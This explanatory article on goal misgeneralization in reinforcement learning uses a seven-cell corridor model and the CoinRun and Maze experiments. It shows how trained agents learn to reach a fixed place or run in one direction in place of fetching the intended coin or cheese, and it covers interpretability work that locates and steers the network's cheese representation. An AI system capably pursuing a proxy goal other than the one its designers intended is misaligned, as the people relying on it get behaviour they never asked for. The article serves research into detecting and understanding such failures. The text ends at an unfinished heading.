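# Why neural networks learn to reach a place instead of an object when both explain the training reward

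## Why training cannot tell the place from the object

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its designers intended. In many of the clearest examples, an agent learns to fetch an object that is always in the same place, and when someone moves the object, the agent skilfully goes to the old place. In the best-known case, the video game CoinRun, agents run past the coin to the end of the level, where the coin used to be. Reaching the place and reaching the object earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward alone does not explain why the trained networks mostly go to the place. The explanation also depends on how neural networks learn.

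### Rewards, policies and goals

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent observes its environment and picks an action. The action changes the state of the environment, and a reward function assigns a number to that change. One run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the sequence of states and actions along the way is a trajectory. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards. Each reward is usually multiplied by a discount factor just below 1 for every step of delay, so succeeding sooner gives a higher return.

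The agent's policy maps what it observes to probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the average return. The designer writes the reward function, but nobody writes a goal into the network, so its behaviour is whatever these adjustments produce.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes the intended objective, the reward function used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward function the trained agent appears to optimize. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it capably pursues a different objective. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead failed to generalize its capabilities. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022)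 stresses that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward function and feedback are correct throughout. Its definition does not require the network to represent or desire a goal, so "pursues" here describes the agent's behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues give "capably" a formal test. They compare how probable a trajectory is under a mixture of goal-directed agents, one for each candidate reward function, with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small gridworld with a fixed goal, a trajectory that still headed for the old location after the goal moved had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. For a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when the starting point changed, the probability was 0.067. Part of the definition remains informal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it never fixes how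 low "low reward" has to be, though this matters less when there is a single object to fetch.

### A corridor of seven cells

Suppose an agent moves along a row of seven cells. It starts in any of cells 1 to 6 and can step left or right; a step left from cell 1 leaves it where it is. A prize sits in cell 7. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it first enters the prize's cell, and the episode ends when it enters cell 7 or after ten steps. The network receives two numbers, the agent's cell and the prize's cell.

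The designer wants the agent to reach the prize, which is an object goal. A positional proxy for that goal is "reach cell 7", which amounts to "move right" because cell 7 is at the right-hand end of the corridor. During training the prize is always to the agent's right, so "move right" and "move toward the prize" choose the same action in all six training states. If the prize is instead in cell 2 and the agent is in cell 4, "move right" takes the agent to an empty cell at the end of the corridor, while "move toward the prize" takes it left to the prize.

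With the agent in cells 1 to 6 and the prize in some other cell, there are 36 possible arrangements, and training covers only six of them. To do as well as possible in training, a policy that always takes the same action in the same state must move right in those six, but it can move either way in the other 30. That leaves $2^{30}$ policies, a little over a billion, that do equally well in training. They include "move right" and "move toward the prize", which disagree in the 15 arrangements where the prize is on the agent's left. Most of the others mix left and right moves in ways that nobody would describe as pursuing anything.

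### Equal rewards give equal gradients

The corridor's designer could have used either of two reward functions. The object reward pays 1 for entering the prize's cell, and the place reward pays 1 for entering cell 7. The agent has twelve possible moves in training, two from each of six cells. Both functions pay 1 for the step from cell 6 to cell 7 and 0 for the other eleven, so someone who saw only the training logs could not tell which one the designer had used.

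The general argument starts from that agreement. A transition is a state, an action and the state that follows; it is reachable if some policy could bring it about from a training start. Suppose two reward functions agree on every reachable transition. The return of a trajectory $\tau$ is a discounted sum over its transitions,

$$G(\tau)=\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

so every trajectory that can occur in training has the same return under both functions. A policy with weights $w$ fixes how probable each trajectory is, and the reward function plays no part in those probabilities. Equal returns with equal probabilities have equal averages. The expected return $J(w)$ is therefore the same under both reward functions at every setting of the weights, including the random ones at the start.

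Two functions that are equal everywhere also have the same slope everywhere, and the slope is what training follows. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write out the standard formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\nabla_w J(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\,G(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)\Big].$$

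Here $\pi_w(a_t\mid o_t)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a_t$ after observation $o_t$. The update makes the actions in a trajectory more probable in proportion to the trajectory's return. Reward enters only through $G(\tau)$, so swapping one reward function for the other changes neither the expected gradient nor any individual update. Two training runs with the same random numbers, one on the object reward and one on the place reward, would finish with identical weights.

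More data from the same distribution cannot distinguish the two functions, because they agree on every transition in the extra episodes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a matching limit for the reverse problem of recovering a reward function from data. Even knowing the exact return of every possible trajectory does not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions. In the corridor, every arrangement with the prize outside cell 7 is unreachable, because no action moves the prize.

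Langosco and colleagues borrow a term for this from that literature, experimental unidentifiability: two reward functions fit all the behaviour seen so far, but some other situation would separate them. Here it would be easy to separate them by moving the object away from its usual place, but this never happens during training. Supervised learning has the same problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that when several cues line up perfectly in a classifier's training set, any of them could be the right one, depending on a later task about which the training set holds no information.

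### When only the best policies agree

Real environments seldom meet such a strict condition. For example, a directional reward that gives 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left disagrees with the object reward on almost every move in the corridor. Under the directional reward, a policy that walks from cell 1 to cell 6 and then moves back and forth between cells 5 and 6 until time runs out scores 4 out of a possible 6 before discounting, but it scores 0 under the object reward. Yet going right at every step is the best policy in training under both rewards.

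Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, build their definitions on this looser kind of agreement. A level is one specific configuration of the environment, such as one maze layout with the cheese in one spot. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, and $V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ its expected return under the proxy $\tilde R$. The level is non-distinguishing when every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

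$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below the best achievable. A level is distinguishing when some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret above a chosen margin on the intended goal.

If two rewards are equal on all reachable transitions, every policy earns the same return under both, so the same policies are best and the level is non-distinguishing. The converse is false, as the directional reward shows. When a level is non-distinguishing but the rewards differ on some reachable transitions, they no longer produce the same gradient, so training on one could take a different path from training on the other. The object reward can then count against a policy that pursues the proxy imperfectly, but never against one that pursues it optimally.

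The definition is deliberately one-sided because the question is whether training discourages the proxy. If the prize is in cell 5 and the agent starts in cell 4, every best policy for reaching cell 7 collects the prize on its first step, so the level is non-distinguishing even though the prize has moved. It doesn't matter that some of the best policies for reaching the prize then turn round and never get to cell 7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise describe mazes with the cheese away from its usual corner as distinguishing in most cases, but not all. A distinguishing level doesn't guarantee a penalty either. If two equally short routes lead to the corner and the cheese lies on one of them, an agent heading for the corner may pick up the cheese by luck. And if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, a policy that always follows the proxy can still come close to the best average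 return.

### An input that never varies

The network's input for the prize's cell is 7 at every step of training, so it adds no information about the right action beyond what the agent's own cell provides. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call a variable superfluous if no minimal description of the state includes it. They expect neural networks to learn to ignore variables that are unnecessary for estimating values and choosing actions. The prize's cell is superfluous by this definition in the training corridor.

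Whether a given network does ignore it is another matter. A network small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on the details. Let it compute a score $z$ and step right with probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that a positive score favours right. Suppose

$$z = u\,a + v\,p + b,$$

where $a$ is the agent's cell, $p$ is the prize's cell, and the weights $u$, $v$ and $b$ all start at zero. In every training state a step right brings the reward closer, so the expected gradient always pushes the score up. Both inputs are positive numbers, which means that all three weights rise and stay positive. The score is then positive in every arrangement, including the one with the agent in cell 4 and the prize in cell 2. This network has learned to move right.

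If the network receives the prize's offset from the agent instead of the two cell numbers, its score is $z = v\,(p-a) + b$. The offset runs from 1 to 6 in training. Each state's contribution to the gradient for $v$ is its contribution to the gradient for $b$ multiplied by the offset, so $v$ grows faster than $b$. When the prize is on the left, the offset is −1 or lower, so the score is at most $b - v$, which is negative. This network therefore goes left, toward the prize, in all 15 arrangements where the two rules disagree. The two calculations used the same task, reward and algorithm, and differed only in the format of the input.

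### What is left to decide

Inductive bias is the general name for anything in the architecture, the initial weights or the training algorithm that favours one solution over another when both fit the training data equally well. The usage goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes his definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond consistency with the training examples. Since reaching the place and reaching the object earn the same reward in training, inductive bias determines which one the network learns, with some influence from chance. Shah and colleagues mention the random initial weights as one source of chance. Langosco and colleagues conclude that goal misgeneralization is unavoidable in such environments if the algorithm's biases do not match the intended behaviour.

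The indistinguishability argument applies equally to the place and the prize, so it doesn't predict which one a network will learn, and indeed the second of the two small networks went to the prize. To explain the bias towards the place, Langosco and colleagues conjecture that the proxies networks pick up are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because a proxy uses features that are simpler or that the model's inductive biases favour, or because it is denser, meaning that it yields reward more often along the way.

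Density explains little when the object is fixed. "Reach cell 7" and "reach the prize" are each rewarded once. "Move right" is denser, but the environment never rewards steps to the right, so it is unclear how their frequency would speed up learning. The remaining possibility is that the positional features are "simpler or more favoured", which covers at least three explanations, one or more of which could be true. According to the simplicity explanation, training tends to produce less complex solutions, and the positional rule is less complex because it can leave out where the object is. According to the salience explanation, a network can extract and use position more easily than the features that identify the object. According to the learning-speed explanation, the network learns the positional rule sooner, and once that rule earns the reward, little training signal is left to teach the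 network about the object.

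## CoinRun: the agent that runs right and misses the coin

Researchers at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game, to test whether agents can handle levels they have never seen (Cobbe et al., 2019, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right, where a wall closes the level off. The obstacles between them, such as lava, saws and moving monsters, kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for taking the coin. An episode ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the layout, length and difficulty vary, but the coin is always at the end.

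Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment and reported it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the goal misgeneralization paper. They used CoinRun, one of 16 games with generated levels in the Procgen suite. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, designed the suite so that success would depend mainly on recognising the important objects on the screen and reacting to them. The agent has no memory and picks each action using only the current screen, a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. Koch and colleagues trained it for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes successful actions more probable while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

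The training set contained 100,000 levels. The number matters because agents trained on only a few levels tend to memorize them. Across Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. In the original CoinRun, a similar network solved about 67% of new levels after training on 100 levels, and about 98% after training on unlimited levels.

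For the test, Koch and colleagues generated new levels and put the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent still jumped the gaps and dodged the monsters. It sometimes ran into the coin on the way, but often missed it and carried on to the end of the level. Reaching the wall without the coin doesn't end the episode, so the agent usually had time to go back, but it stayed at the wall.

### How completely the agent ignores the coin

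An agent that runs right collects many coins just because they lie in its path, so we can't tell from a score well above zero whether it is also somewhat attracted to the coin.

Shah and colleagues replicated the CoinRun experiment and also tested their agent on levels where the coin was present but invisible. The agent earned nearly the same reward as when the coin was visible. They concluded that it was picking up coins by chance as it moved to the end of the level.

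In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. The baseline collected the moved coin in 55.50% of levels, against 59.13% for the trained agent, which they tested on 50,000 levels. If the baseline played a similar number, chance variation between levels is far too small to explain the gap of 3.63 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent collected more coins without seeking them, simply because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends and so survived to bump into more of them. They also observed it jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

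Their figures also show that the collection rate is a poor measure of an agent's goal. The company Aligned AI, where some of the team worked, had a proprietary algorithm that let an agent form two guesses about the reward from unlabelled test levels. After a human picked the coin as the right guess, the agent trained on that guess and collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. This agent turned back for coins it had passed, but it beat the standard agent by less than 13 percentage points, because an agent that just runs right already collects most of the coins that a coin-seeking agent does.

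The absolute numbers also depend on the set-up. Armstrong and colleagues note that their score differs considerably from the one in the 2022 goal misgeneralization paper, and that one of its authors attributed this to a different baseline. The invisible coin test is better evidence than either score about what the agent responds to, because it changes what the agent can see but not its skill.

### A few misplaced coins in training

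Koch and colleagues trained separate agents with the coin in a random place 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the time, then tested them all on levels where it was always in a random place. The more often the coin had been randomly placed in training, the less often agents ran to the end without it. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same experiments (jbkjr is Jack Koch's user name). A commenter there, adamShimi, pointed out that 2% was enough to cut these failures to about a third.

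The agent had even less to gain from using the coin than the 2% figure suggests. If a policy that ignores the coin still collects 59% of randomly placed coins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it misses the other 41%. With random coins in 2% of episodes, it loses the reward in about 0.8% of all episodes, and in some of those the agent would have died whatever its goal. So the agent switched from running right to a rule that uses the coin for a gain of less than 1% in average reward.

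Training still included many corrections in absolute terms. An optimal agent in the original game needs between 50 and 500 steps per level, so 200 million steps would be about 400,000 to 4 million episodes. On the same assumptions, between 3,200 and 32,000 of those episodes would have penalized running past the coin. The result is good reason to call the preference for running right weak relative to the reward, but it doesn't show that a handful of examples would be enough to overcome it.

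Koch and colleagues suggest that networks learn to run to the end because moving as far right as possible is simple in terms of actions. adamShimi noted that heading for the corner of a maze, as agents did in another experiment in the same paper, seems considerably more complex than always moving right. If a larger difference in complexity between the proxy and the intended goal took more examples to overcome, CoinRun should be one of the harder cases to correct, yet very few randomly placed coins were enough to correct the agent. Simplicity may matter only when the two goals earn almost the same reward, or the difference in complexity may be smaller than it seems.

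The same commenter noticed that the agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomly placed coins went up. adamShimi guessed that the agents learned from a few such coins that they had to do something more complicated than run right, but didn't get good at it.

Shah and colleagues found another way to get the agent to seek the coin. They used a different training algorithm (V-MPO), gave the network a memory, and averaged the results over ten training runs with different random seeds. When the coin was always at the end of the level, the agents failed in the same way. The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random within the rightmost 20% of every level. These agents collected coins anywhere in the level, including places where no coin had appeared during training. They had learned something about the coin itself, so both the network and the algorithm were capable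 of it.

### The actor learns a direction and the critic learns a place

A PPO agent has two outputs, which in these experiments came from one shared image-processing network. The actor is the policy, and the critic gives a single number, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come. During training, an action that turns out better than the critic's estimate becomes more probable. After training, the agent acts on the actor's output alone, so its behavior is unaffected even if the critic's estimate is wrong or conflicts with the actor.

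In the 2022 version of the paper, Langosco and colleagues tested the two separately. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Attribution maps, which show how sensitive the estimate is to each pixel, highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence than the image comparison. Langosco and colleagues say that the coin might still matter somewhat, and that the sign of an attribution is often hard to interpret.

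To test the actor, they built levels with an end wall that the character could walk through. If the actor's behavior matched the critic's value estimates, the agent would stop at the wall or come back to it after passing through. Instead, it kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate typically peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

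The critic had therefore learned to value a place, which it recognised by the wall, while the actor had learned to run right. Neither had learned to rely on the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's rule "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy" and warn that an actor could go wrong in this way even if its critic had learned the true values.

Training never penalized the disagreement between the actor and the critic. A successful episode ended at the coin, so the agent never spent a step beyond the wall and nothing taught the actor to stop there. The two outputs may also have learned different rules because they have different jobs, though the experiments do not test this. With a discount factor of 0.999, the discounted value of a coin 500 steps away is about 0.61 of its full value, while a coin within reach keeps nearly all of it. The critic therefore needs some sign that the end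 is near to estimate value accurately. The actor can do well with much less information, because apart from avoiding obstacles, the best action is to move right at any distance from the end.

The critic learned to rely on one of two visual cues that always appeared together, the wall and the coin, so it did not simply learn position over appearance. The wall is much larger than the coin and may well be easier for a network to use, but the experiments did not vary the size of either, so this is a guess. The wall's salience would not explain the actor's behavior in any case, because an agent that runs through the wall and keeps going is not using it as a target.

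### When the coin is off the screen

CoinRun's view scrolls with the agent, which might explain much of this without any general preference for position. Cobbe and colleagues describe each image in the original game as centred on the agent, and Procgen's version does the same by default. They give the image's size in pixels, not as a share of the level, so how long the coin stays hidden can only be inferred. But the number and length of a level's sections depend on its difficulty, and the longest levels take an optimal agent about 500 steps, so the coin is very probably off the screen for most of that time.

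An agent without memory can't head for a coin that isn't in the image, so any successful policy has to go right until the coin appears. The intended behaviour is therefore to run right while no coin is visible and go to the coin once it is. The proxy is to run right the whole time. In training, this difference didn't matter because a coin that came into view was always further to the right.

This makes it less strange that the agent learns to run right. An agent pursuing the coin also has to run right for most of the level, so the two rules are related. The overlap also fits both the simplicity and the learning-speed explanations, because running right leaves out a part that the intended policy has to include, and the agent can start earning rewards before it has learned that part.

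But the scrolling view can't be the whole explanation. Coins in the rightmost 20% of a long level are also off the screen for most of it, and Shah and colleagues' agents learned to collect those and coins elsewhere as well. So a long stretch with no coin in view doesn't prevent a network from learning to use the coin when it appears. The last part of the level made the difference, because running right was enough to get a coin against the wall but sometimes missed one placed short of it.

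The scrolling view may also affect how the agent responds to coins it has already passed. The agent stays in the middle of the image, and in training the coin was always ahead of it, so no coin ever appeared in the left half. An agent stuck at the wall with a coin behind it therefore sees an image unlike any from training, and its network may not respond to the coin as it would elsewhere. This doesn't explain why the agent misses the coin in the first place, because a coin further along the level normally comes into view on the right, as it did in training, and the agent still runs past it.

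### Whether running right gives a denser signal

As in the corridor, running right is the denser goal, but the game never rewards steps to the right. If density matters here, it has to affect learning through the critic.

A simplified case shows how it could. Actor-critic training judges each step by comparing the critic's estimates before and after it:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

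Here $r_t$ is the reward for the step, $V$ is the critic's estimate and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. PPO combines several of these differences to determine whether an action becomes more or less probable. Suppose there are no obstacles, the coin is worth 1, and the critic is accurate for an agent that heads straight for the coin. With $k$ steps to go, the estimate is $\gamma^{k-1}$. A step to the right then gives a difference of zero, because the estimate already accounts for that step. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the difference is −0.1% of the current estimate for standing still and about −0.2% for a step to the left. Early in training, when most attempts fail, the estimate should climb more steeply toward the end of the level, and steps to the right would then give positive differences.

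So the agent can get feedback on every step from a reward that it receives once. This feedback doesn't favour the place over the coin, which is a problem for the density explanation. In training, each step toward the wall was also a step toward the coin, and $V$ rose by the same amount whether one measures distance to the wall or to the coin.

Density may still matter in combination with the scrolling view. When an image contains no coin, the feedback can strengthen the tendency to go right but not a response to the coin. If most images in a long level lack a coin, most of the feedback would strengthen the directional rule. This is a plausible explanation for why the network would learn that rule faster, though density is only part of the reason. It would be easy to test by showing the agent the whole level at once.

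Langosco and colleagues invoke density most directly to explain a different game, in which an agent collects keys and earns a reward for each chest it opens with one. They trained the agent with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests in the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because keys are less sparse than the reward. The keys are objects in varying places, so any effect of density in this game isn't a preference for position.

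### Whether the network detects the coin

An agent might run past the coin because its network never detects it, or because the network detects it but the policy doesn't use that information. The first possibility would fit a strong form of the salience explanation, in which the coin is too hard to detect.

Some evidence against that comes from an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun, which other researchers had already analyzed for features, patterns of activity in a hidden layer that respond to particular things in the image. One feature clearly responded to coins, and the coin also seemed to raise the critic's estimate. jbkjr and Langosco then ran the same published agent in levels with the coin moved. Like their own agents, it went to the end of the level and ignored the coin unless it ran into it by accident, so a network can evidently contain a coin detector even when the agent it controls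 runs past coins.

When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to images with the coin in random places, the coin generally stopped contributing to the critic's estimate. There was no longer one feature for coins; several features responded to images with coins, some of them to coins together with saws or coloured ground. They thought the network was sensitive to the coin in some way that depended on its surroundings, and called the results "somewhat inconclusive". The result was clearer when they followed the critic's estimate through one full episode. The estimate may have reacted to the coin, but it reacted far more strongly when the agent was about to reach the far wall.

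Jacob Hilton, who had helped them with the tools, raised several problems in a comment on the post. The published agent had learned on the original CoinRun, where small grey squares in the top left corner of the image show the agent's speed. The levels with moved coins came from the Procgen version, which lacks these squares. The test changed more than the position of the coin, and the missing squares could explain part of the change in the features. This affects the analysis of the published agent much more than the main result, since Koch and colleagues trained and tested their own agents on Procgen levels.

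Hilton also pointed out that they had used the moved-coin images both to select the most important features and to measure what those features did, so the coin feature might still have contributed to the critic's estimate, but too little to be selected. If its contribution did fall, the earlier layers might have responded less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or the later layers might have given that response less weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both. Separating the two effects would require selecting the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their effects on levels with moved coins.

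The analysis also covered only the critic, while the actor chooses the moves that take the agent past the coin. It does show that at least one network trained on ordinary CoinRun could detect the coin in familiar surroundings. This counts against the idea that the coin is too hard to see, but a weaker form of the salience explanation remains possible, in which the network can detect the coin but the wall or a fixed direction is easier for it to use.

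## Maze agents trained with the cheese in or near one corner

In CoinRun the coin is off the screen for most of a level, so the agent has to run right whichever goal it ends up with. Langosco and colleagues ran another experiment in Maze, a Procgen game in which a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. Unlike the coin, the cheese is always in view, because the network receives a picture of the whole maze at every step.

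The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner. The mazes vary in size up to 25 by 25 squares, and the game fills the space around the smaller ones with wall. A maze has no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The mouse gets a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The original game puts the cheese in a random square, but Langosco and colleagues put it in the upper right corner of every training maze. They used the same kind of network, the same algorithm and the same amount of training as in CoinRun. When they tested the agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner.

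Neither a limited view nor a difference in density can explain this result. The positional rule is also less obviously the simpler one here than in CoinRun, because both goals require the agent to find a route past the dead ends and differ only in the target. The corner's position in the image changes with the size of the maze, so to find it without using the cheese, the network has to detect where the maze ends. To find the cheese, it has to detect a small object that always looks the same.

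### Cheese anywhere in a corner region

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the cheese in a random free square of a region in the upper right corner. The region's side ranged from 1 to 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese was placed completely at random. But the improvement was gradual, and the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues call this persistence "somewhat surprising" because the corner was no longer a perfect proxy.

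If training selects first for reward, and inductive bias only breaks ties among the policies that earn the most, it is surprising for an agent to prefer the corner after training with the cheese placed anywhere in a region of 5 by 5 squares. Such a tie could explain the experiment with the cheese fixed in the corner, where going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. In the larger region, the two policies earn different rewards. Suppose that 15 of the 25 squares are free of walls and that the route to the corner crosses seven of them. A mouse that goes to the corner and stops there will find the cheese in 7 mazes out of 15, while a mouse that goes to the cheese will find it every time. Training should then eliminate the policy of going to the corner.

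This persistence is more surprising when compared with CoinRun, where a few randomly placed coins prevented most of the failures even though ignoring the coin lost the agent very little reward. In the maze, a policy that always went to the corner would lose about half its reward. The results probably differ because the random coins could be anywhere in a level, while the cheese always stayed in the same region of the maze. Training therefore penalized agents for going to the exact corner, but never for going to that region.

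In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 15 maze agents, each trained with the cheese in a region at one corner. The regions ranged from 1 by 1 to 15 by 15 squares. The agents trained on the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the 5 by 5 squares nearest the corner. This may be because every free square in the 2 by 2 region is at most two steps from the corner, so a mouse can go to the corner, look around briefly and collect nearly the full reward. In a wider region, two squares that are close together in the picture can lie at the ends of different branches, and the mouse may have to choose the right branch long before it reaches the cheese.

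### Choosing between the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues studied most closely the agent trained with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region. Its network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers, which process an image by applying the same small filters across it. In the largest mazes, the region covers 25 of 625 squares, or 4%.

To find out what this agent pursues elsewhere, Mini and colleagues used mazes with a decision square, the place where the route to the cheese and the route to the top-right corner separate. Some mazes have none because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so an agent heading for either one would reach the cheese. The researchers sampled 10,000 mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

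This is much better evidence of pursuit than the collection rates in CoinRun, because the mouse had to leave the route to the corner to get the cheese. The agent trained with the cheese in the 5 by 5 region therefore goes to the cheese more often than not, even in places where it never found it in training. But it fails in more than a quarter of these mazes, too often to call it a cheese-seeking agent that makes occasional mistakes.

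The failures follow a pattern. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate from the layout of a maze whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always guessing "yes" would be right in 71.4% of cases. With three distances as inputs, the regression was right in 82.4%:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner;
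- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as each of these increased. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most. Leaving it out lowered prediction accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two lowered it by less than one percentage point.

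*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier post on the same network, describes one maze in which the mouse makes a detour of four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't make a detour of two squares for cheese further away. The post's comments include a map of results from 10,000 mazes, in which the mouse always finds cheese inside the training region and finds it less often the further the cheese is from the corner.

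The effect of straight-line distance is harder to explain as sensible pursuit of a reward. A mouse can't walk through walls, so an optimal policy would depend only on the number of steps to the cheese. Turner and colleagues had predicted that cheese would attract the mouse more when it was close in a straight line, even if the path was long. The statistics support this only weakly. The two distances are strongly correlated (0.886), and Mini and colleagues say they are more confident about the effect of the number of steps.

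In some mazes the mouse goes to neither the cheese nor the corner, and in others it heads up and to the right but settles well short of the corner. Turner and colleagues say they first dismissed such cases as exceptions but later decided this was a mistake. The positional part of the agent's behaviour may be more a tendency to move toward one side of the maze than to go to a precise spot.

### Finding the cheese inside the network

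An agent could show this pattern without using the cheese's location much, for example by wandering more in some mazes than in others. Mini and colleagues therefore looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the image to an action. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers that roughly preserves the layout of the image. By moving the cheese and watching the grids, they found 11 channels with high values wherever the cheese was.

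A channel that tracks the cheese might still have no influence on the mouse. To test this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in the 11 channels with the values those channels had in a different maze. If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the location of the cheese, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When it is in different places, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

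Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The gap shows that the channels pass on the cheese's location and that the mouse's choices depend on it. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry some other information about the maze.

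A control experiment gave a weaker result in the same direction. Averaged over all free squares in 30 mazes, swaps in the cheese channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese was in a random place and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's location made no clear difference. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger contrast in the cheese channels. They point out that many trivial changes can produce the same average as a few changes at important junctions.

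The researchers could also steer the mouse by changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Setting a single number in one cheese channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse toward the matching part of the maze, though this worked less well for targets far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself was more effective than editing all 11 channels, so the network must also use the cheese's location in ways these channels don't capture.

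The effect of swapping in a false cheese location depended on where that location was, as in the statistics on real cheese. When the borrowed values placed the cheese near the training region, the mouse went there. When they placed it far away, such as in the bottom-right corner, the mouse usually went to the top right, even though the network still had the information about the cheese.

### Subtracting the cheese

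Another intervention changed all 128 channels at once. Mini and colleagues ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without it. The difference between the two sets of activations is what they call the cheese vector. They then subtracted it from the activations at every later step:

$$a' = a - \left(a^{\text{start}}_{\text{cheese}} - a^{\text{start}}_{\text{no cheese}}\right).$$

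Here $a$ denotes the normal activations and $a'$ the modified ones. At the starting square, the subtraction exactly reproduces the activations for a maze without cheese. At other squares, the mouse's new position changes the activations, so an exact match isn't guaranteed.

Even so, the subtraction lowered the median probability of stepping toward the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes, and the mouse mostly headed for the corner instead. Random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the network in general.

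Subtracting the cheese vector seems mostly to hide the cheese at one location. In several mazes, the mouse then behaved just as it did when the cheese was really absent, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector had almost no effect, though it should have increased cheese-seeking if the vector measured how much the mouse wants cheese.

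Mini and colleagues also computed a vector for the top right corner. They edited a maze so that its open squares reached further into that corner, and took the difference between the activations for the edited and original mazes. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner, but subtracting it did not drive the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced the effects of both changes. That suggests the network handles the two targets at least partly separately, and that the attraction to the corner remains when the network stops responding to the cheese.

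These results rule out one form of the salience explanation for this agent, since it detects the cheese and can act on it even when the cheese is far from the corner. The explanation could still hold for the agent trained with the cheese fixed in the corner. That network never needed to locate the cheese separately from the corner, and it may have no comparable channels. Comparing the two networks' channels would show whether the network trained with fixed cheese doesn't represent the cheese or represents it without acting on it.

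### Does inductive bias only break ties?

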